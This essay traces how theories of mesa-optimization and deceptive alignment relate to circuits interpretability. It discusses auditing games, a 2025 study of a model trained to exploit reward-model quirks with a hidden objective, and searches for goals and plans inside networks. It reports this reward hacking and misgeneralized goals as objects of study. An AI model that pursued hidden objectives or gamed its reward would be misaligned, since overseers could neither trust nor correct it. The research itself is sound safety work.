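They define an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score well on an objective it represents explicitly. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimizer, because the person who designed it did the searching. An image classifier usually isn't one either. A network that predicts the results of several plans and picks the best would be. In that case there are two searches, one inside the other:

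training: choose weights θ to maximize O_base(what the network with weights θ does)

network: choose an action a to maximize O_mesa(what the network predicts a will lead to)

Programmers write the base objective, O_base, but the inner optimizer's objective, O_mesa, is whatever objective happened to produce good results in training. Hubinger and colleagues call the inner optimizer a mesa-optimizer, from a Greek word for "below". The inner alignment problem, as they define it, is the task of making the two objectives agree.

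"Risks from Learned Optimization" gives the example of an agent trained to walk through mazes in which every door is red. The base objective gives 1 point for reaching a door. In 1,000 training mazes, an agent whose goal is to reach doors and an agent whose goal is to reach red things could each score 1,000. If the doors are then blue and the mazes contain other red objects, the door-seeking agent still scores 1,000, while the red-seeking agent may score zero. The red-seeking agent still walks competently, but to the wrong place, which is why such failures worry safety researchers more than ordinary errors do.

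On this definition, whether a network is an optimizer depends on the algorithm it runs, not on its behavior. Any system, even a brick, behaves as if its objective were to do what it does. Establishing that a network has a mesa-objective would require looking inside it, which gave safety researchers a good reason to want the kind of knowledge that circuits research might provide.

It gave them much less help with what to look for, because the definition refers to a search and an explicitly represented objective but doesn't specify what either would look like in a few million weights. In a footnote, Hubinger and colleagues say they are unsure whether search is necessary or sufficient for the coherent, unsafe behavior they are worried about.

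### Olah's views on safety in 2019

Olah was already interested in safety. In 2016 he co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* with Dario Amodei, Paul Christiano and three others. They illustrated five problems with an imaginary cleaning robot, which might, for example, earn its reward by closing its eyes so that it sees no mess. They treated these as problems for ordinary machine-learning research and mentioned transparency only among related topics.

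Hubinger's November 2019 post, published under the username evhub, is the fullest account of what Olah thought interpretability could do for safety. It lists four uses in Olah's order of importance.

The first idea was auditing, in which developers would inspect what a model had learned before releasing it, and start again if they found something dangerous. Olah's team at OpenAI was practicing with an "auditing game". One researcher secretly altered a network, and another had to identify the change using only interpretability tools, without looking at the network's mistakes. The altered network might, for example, label any image containing both a dog and a cat as a rifle.

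Deliberate design came next. Researchers mostly improved models by trying things and keeping what scored well. If they understood why a model worked, they might also see how it would fail. Olah compared them to people who have only seen bridges built by piling up wood without engineering principles. Such people may not realize what to worry about in a bigger bridge, but once they have seen an engineer's calculations, they will notice when a design lacks them.

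The third use was feedback on process. A training procedure could reward a model for how it reached an answer as well as for the answer itself. Olah and his coauthors had suggested this in 2018, and had also seen the risk that the model might learn to look good in the interface.

The last was to build "microscopes not agents". People would train a system to predict rather than act, examine its internals to find out what it had learned, and then act on that knowledge themselves. For example, a linguist could study everything a translation program had learned about the two languages. Olah thought microscopes would probably lose to agents commercially, but he had not entirely given up on them.

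Filan's review of evhub's post proposed the game of Go as a test of the microscope idea. Players had learned a good deal from the moves that Go programs chose, but as far as Filan knew, nobody had learned anything about Go from a program's internals. A 2023 study has since had more success with chess. Lisa Schut and colleagues extracted concepts from the internals of the chess program AlphaZero and taught them to four grandmasters through puzzles. The grandmasters then did better on new puzzles that used the same concepts. The success was small, and it came in a game where AlphaZero can check every answer.

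A worry about agents clearly influenced the microscope proposal, which aimed to avoid building them. But the idea of reading knowledge out of a network was older. Olah had compared a network to a telescope in a post about visualizing representations, where he said the remarkable part is what one learns about the stars. In a comment on evhub's post, he credited whatever alignment researchers found new in his views to "a separate intellectual community loosely clustered around Distill". He wrote that the thinking of Shan Carter and Michael Nielsen had deeply influenced the microscope idea and that Nick Cammarata had coined the term.

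That comment carries some weight because Olah was writing on a forum for alignment researchers and could easily have flattered them. The post itself is weaker evidence of what influenced him, because Hubinger wrote it. It uses terms such as "mesa-optimization" and "deceptive alignment", which Hubinger had helped introduce five months earlier.

Olah also wrote that he was probably driven more by aesthetics than by optimism, and that the inner workings of networks had preoccupied him for nearly seven years. His interest therefore began in about 2012, before either MIRI's agenda or *Concrete Problems*. Safety gave him reasons to think the work was important, but it was probably not why he started.

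### What the circuits papers took

The problems, concepts and methods of circuits research each give a different answer to whether agent theory influenced it.

Circuits research was partly motivated by safety, at least after it moved to language models. Elhage and colleagues began their 2021 paper on transformers with the concern that people kept discovering unexpected and sometimes harmful abilities in models years after training. They hoped that reverse engineering would explain current safety problems and perhaps anticipate future ones. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues described a more specific aim, which they called "enumerative safety". They wanted to be able to list every feature in a model so that they could state that the model does not do certain things.

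A footnote in the same paper explains why a list would not be enough. A model that understands the world has to represent deception, just as an honest detective does, so it will have features for deceptive behavior. A safety claim would have to be subtler, for instance that no such feature takes part in certain circuits. This is close to what Hubinger's group was worried about. Still, the paper credits the safety idea to Nelson Elhage and Dario Amodei, two of its authors, who could have worried about deception without having read any agent theory.

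The researchers' day-to-day work had little to do with goals. They studied how a network detects a curve, how a transformer copies a phrase, and how five features fit into two dimensions. Olsson and colleagues did consider whether in-context learning might hide a learned optimizer, but only after they had found their mechanism.

For concepts, the reference lists are the best evidence.

| Paper | Agents, goals or decision theory | Neuroscience and biology | Other outside fields |
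|---|---|---|---|
| *Zoom In* (44 references) | None | Six on biological vision, Uri Alon's systems biology textbook and Hooke's *Micrographia* | Kuhn's history of science |
| *Toy Models* (57 references) | None | Four on how biological neurons encode information, and Alon's textbook | About a dozen on compressed sensing |

The discussion of related work in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* fits the same pattern. It covers the vision circuits, earlier studies of attention heads, mathematical descriptions of transformers and tools for visualizing models, but no theory of agency.

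A missing citation doesn't prove a missing influence, since people also absorb ideas from conversation, and these researchers talked a lot. Olah and colleagues thank both Hubinger and Filan in *Zoom In*, though only in a list of forty colleagues and friends. The 2021 paper more warmly thanks five people for "generous and detailed feedback", including Hubinger and Vladimir Mikulik, who had co-written *Risks from Learned Optimization*. *Toy Models* also acknowledges both of them, as well as Christiano.

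These acknowledgments do not describe what the feedback changed. By contrast, the thanks to Brian Wandell in *Zoom In* mention tuning curves, which appear in the paper's experiments. No similar acknowledgment links a theorist of agency to a particular analysis.

Agent foundations and circuits research came closest to sharing a method when Hubinger, by then a research fellow at MIRI, the home of agent foundations, took up the circuits researchers' problem using their kind of toy model and without needing decision theory. In *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (2022), he, Adam Jermyn and Nicholas Schiefer changed how toy networks were initialized and trained so that each neuron responded to one feature. They found that, at least in some limits, this might not reduce performance. Elhage and colleagues include this work among the comments on their own paper.

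### Looking for goals and plans in networks

From 2023 on, several groups looked inside networks for something like a goal or a plan, some starting with much more theory than others.

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), Alexander Turner, Ulisse Mini and colleagues studied an agent much like the one in the red-door example. Other researchers had trained it to steer a mouse to a piece of cheese that was always near the top right corner of the maze. When the cheese is elsewhere, the mouse sometimes goes to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. Turner's team compared activations on mazes that differed only in where the cheese was, and found 11 channels that tracked its position, out of 128 in a layer about halfway through the network. Raising a single activation in one of these channels could draw the mouse toward a chosen spot, although this worked much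 better for some spots than for others.

Shard theory influenced this work by Turner's group. It is an informal account in which a trained agent has several goals that become active in different contexts, instead of one objective that it always maximizes. Before publishing the results, the group asked other researchers to predict them. The mouse fits shard theory fairly well, but the group located the channels in the network by moving the cheese, without guidance from the theory.

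A maze-solver can do well with good habits alone, so the mouse is poor evidence of planning. Sokoban is a harder test because the player must push boxes onto targets and can't pull them, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Thomas Bush and colleagues examined a Sokoban-playing network that had no built-in planner. It had three recurrent layers, each run three times before every move.

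The researchers guessed that, for each square of the board, a planner would need to represent the direction from which the player will next step onto it and the direction in which a box will next leave it. Linear probes could read both from the matching position in the network's activations. Plans grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and the network revised them when they ran into an obstacle. Writing a different plan into the activations often made the player follow it. The network became able to use extra thinking time at about the same stage of training as it began to form plans.

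This is probably the best match so far for the search that Hubinger's group described. The match is less clear for the other half of the group's definition, an objective used to score plans, because the researchers read out only the network's plans. The researchers took their idea of planning from reinforcement learning, where people have built planners for decades. They needed to know what a plan in Sokoban consists of, which is much less than knowing what a goal is.

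Jack Lindsey, Joshua Batson and others at Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhymes. Given the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it", the model wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". The researchers found that features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the end of the first line, before the model had written any of the second. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features there, the new line ended in "habit". When they inserted "green" instead, the model wrote a line that led up sensibly to "green". Over a sample of 25 poems, the inserted word ended the line about 70% of the time. The researchers had set out to show that the model did not plan ahead, but they found that it did, using attribution graphs that did not assume the model had plans.

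In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues, including Hubinger and Olah, ran an exercise much like the 2019 auditing game with a language model. They invented 52 quirks of reward models, the systems that grade a language model's answers during training, and taught the model about them. One was that reward models give higher scores to recipes that include chocolate. They then trained the model to exploit 47 of these quirks, and it began to exploit the other five as well, which suggests that it had learned something like a general aim of scoring well with reward models.

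Four teams had to find out what was wrong with the model without knowing about its training. Three had access to its weights and training data, and all three uncovered the hidden objective, partly by using sparse autoencoders. The fourth could only talk to the model, and failed. This partly answers Filan's question about how the auditors were getting on. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of interpretability, because the successful teams also had the training data. The designers had also planted the objective using documents that describe it in plain English, so the auditors could recognize it from features and texts about reward models. Auditors might not have such descriptions to help them recognize a goal that arose by itself.

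### A study that began with a theory

In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in Their Residual Stream* (2024), Adam Shai and colleagues calculated what a transformer's activations should look like before they examined any. They based the calculation on computational mechanics, a branch of physics concerned with how much of the past a predictor has to remember.

Imagine a machine with two hidden settings, A and B. It prints 1 with probability 80% in setting A and 20% in setting B, and otherwise prints 0. After each symbol it keeps its setting with probability 90%. Someone who sees only the symbols can keep track of how likely each setting is:

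new belief in j = Σᵢ bᵢ P(x | i) P(i→j) / Σᵢ bᵢ P(x | i)

Here bᵢ is the current belief in setting i, x is the symbol just printed, and P(i→j) is the probability of moving from i to j. If an observer starts at 50% for A and sees a 1, the belief in A rises to 74%. If a 0 follows, it falls to about 43%. Each history of symbols leads to a point on a line between "certainly A" and "certainly B".

When a machine has three hidden settings, an observer's beliefs about its current setting can be plotted as points in a triangle. For one machine that Shai and colleagues chose, the points that an ideal observer can reach form a fractal. They trained a small transformer to predict the machine's next symbol, then looked for a linear map from its residual stream to the triangle. The mapped activations reproduced the fractal after training but not before.

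On another machine, some beliefs lead to the same prediction for the next symbol and differ only in their predictions for later ones. The theory implies that even a network trained only to predict the next symbol should still represent these beliefs separately, since the distinction will soon matter for its predictions. The transformer did represent them separately, though the information was spread over several layers.

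This result would be hard to find by browsing through neurons, because someone who didn't know about the triangle would see a cloud of points with no obvious meaning. It is therefore the best example here of theory guiding what researchers look for. But the theory is about prediction. Its ideal observer has no goals, and its mathematics doesn't distinguish a network that has a goal from one that doesn't.

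### Whether interpretability needs a theory of goals

Someone who doesn't know what a goal is may fail to recognize one when looking at a network's weights. John Wentworth's *Why Agent Foundations?* (2022) develops this idea with an example about electronic equipment that leaks a radio signal. The designers ensure that the leak has zero correlation with the secret signals inside, but a clever eavesdropper still reads the secrets.

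A leak can reveal information about a secret even when the two are uncorrelated. Let the secret X be −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and let the leak be X². The correlation is zero because the positive and negative values of X cancel, yet whenever the leak is 0, the eavesdropper knows that X is 0. Designers who measured mutual information, the quantity Claude Shannon's theory provides for this purpose, would have found a leak of about 0.92 bits. Correlation was a proxy for leaked information, and it failed when an opponent looked for leaks it didn't detect.

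Wentworth thinks "goal" and "optimizer" still lack definitions as good as Shannon's. A researcher can search for a proxy, such as features that track the position of the cheese when a mouse is in a maze. The proxy may work there but fail on a system that training has pushed, even by accident, toward whatever the proxy doesn't cover. Ben Pace raised a similar point in a 2019 comment on evhub's post. He asked how Olah's team thought optimization enters a system, and what would make it possible to find and remove it. Nobody in the thread replied.

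People who make this argument don't usually oppose interpretability. Soares, whose 2014 agenda held that some theory has to come first, wrote in 2023 that he supported interpretability research, though he didn't think all of it should stay public indefinitely. Wentworth has proposed that if a model turns out to contain a general search procedure, researchers could use interpretability to find the part that specifies what it is searching for and replace that with a better target. Turner's mouse is a toy version of this.

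Circuits researchers can reply from their own practice that they never settled what a feature is. In *Toy Models*, Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions. They leaned toward calling something a feature if it would have its own neuron in a sufficiently large network, but warned against becoming attached to any definition too early. They cited Imre Lakatos, a philosopher who showed how mathematicians kept revising the definition of a polyhedron as they tried to prove things about it. Researchers working in this spirit found curve detectors and induction heads.

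This is a good answer to the claim that nobody can make progress without definitions, but it doesn't address Wentworth's main concern, which is about guarantees. A loose notion of "feature" does little harm when the worst outcome is an incomplete catalogue. The looseness matters more if someone intends to certify that a model has no dangerous goal.

Enumerating everything a model represents would not remove the need to know what a goal looks like, as the footnote about deception shows. The list will include deception in any case, so researchers need to know whether the model merely knows about deception or uses it in pursuit of something. To tell these apart, they have to decide which circuits count as pursuing something, which is more or less the question the theorists are asking.

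The studies of actual networks don't settle the dispute, because none of them required researchers to identify an unfamiliar goal without any hint of what it was. In the maze, Sokoban and auditing-game studies, somebody knew the system's intended goal before the search for it began. The rhyming study is the exception, but a plan to end a line with "rabbit" is easy to recognize.

Wentworth's optimism about looking inside networks came largely from biology. In *Book Review*, his 2019 review of Alon's textbook, he recalls having argued that there was no reason to expect organisms or deep neural networks to have structure that people can understand, since nobody designed either to be understood. Alon's book was a major reason he changed his mind. It describes a network of 424 nodes and 519 connections that controls genes in the bacterium *E. coli*. If each connection ended at a random node, about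 1.2 of them (519/424) would connect a node to itself. The real network has 40 such loops. It also has 42 of the three-node patterns called feed-forward loops, while a random network would have about 1.7.

Wentworth and Olah's team took encouragement from the same textbook, which both *Zoom In* and *Toy Models* cite, but they can draw different lessons from it. Biologists found the loops by counting, without a theory of what cells are for. Other parts of the cell made no sense until somebody had the right idea. For example, after a ribosome, the machine that builds proteins, binds a molecule, it spends energy on a side reaction and then waits. This delay reduces errors, though it looks wasteful, because wrong molecules fall off sooner than right ones. If 10 in 1,000 bound molecules are wrong, and the delay loses nine tenths of the wrong ones and one tenth of the right ones, 1 wrong molecule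 remains among 892, and the error rate drops from 1% to about 0.1%. A biologist could have recorded every step of that reaction without knowing that it corrected errors. Similarly, researchers looking for goals in a network's weights could see all the parts and still not know what they do together.
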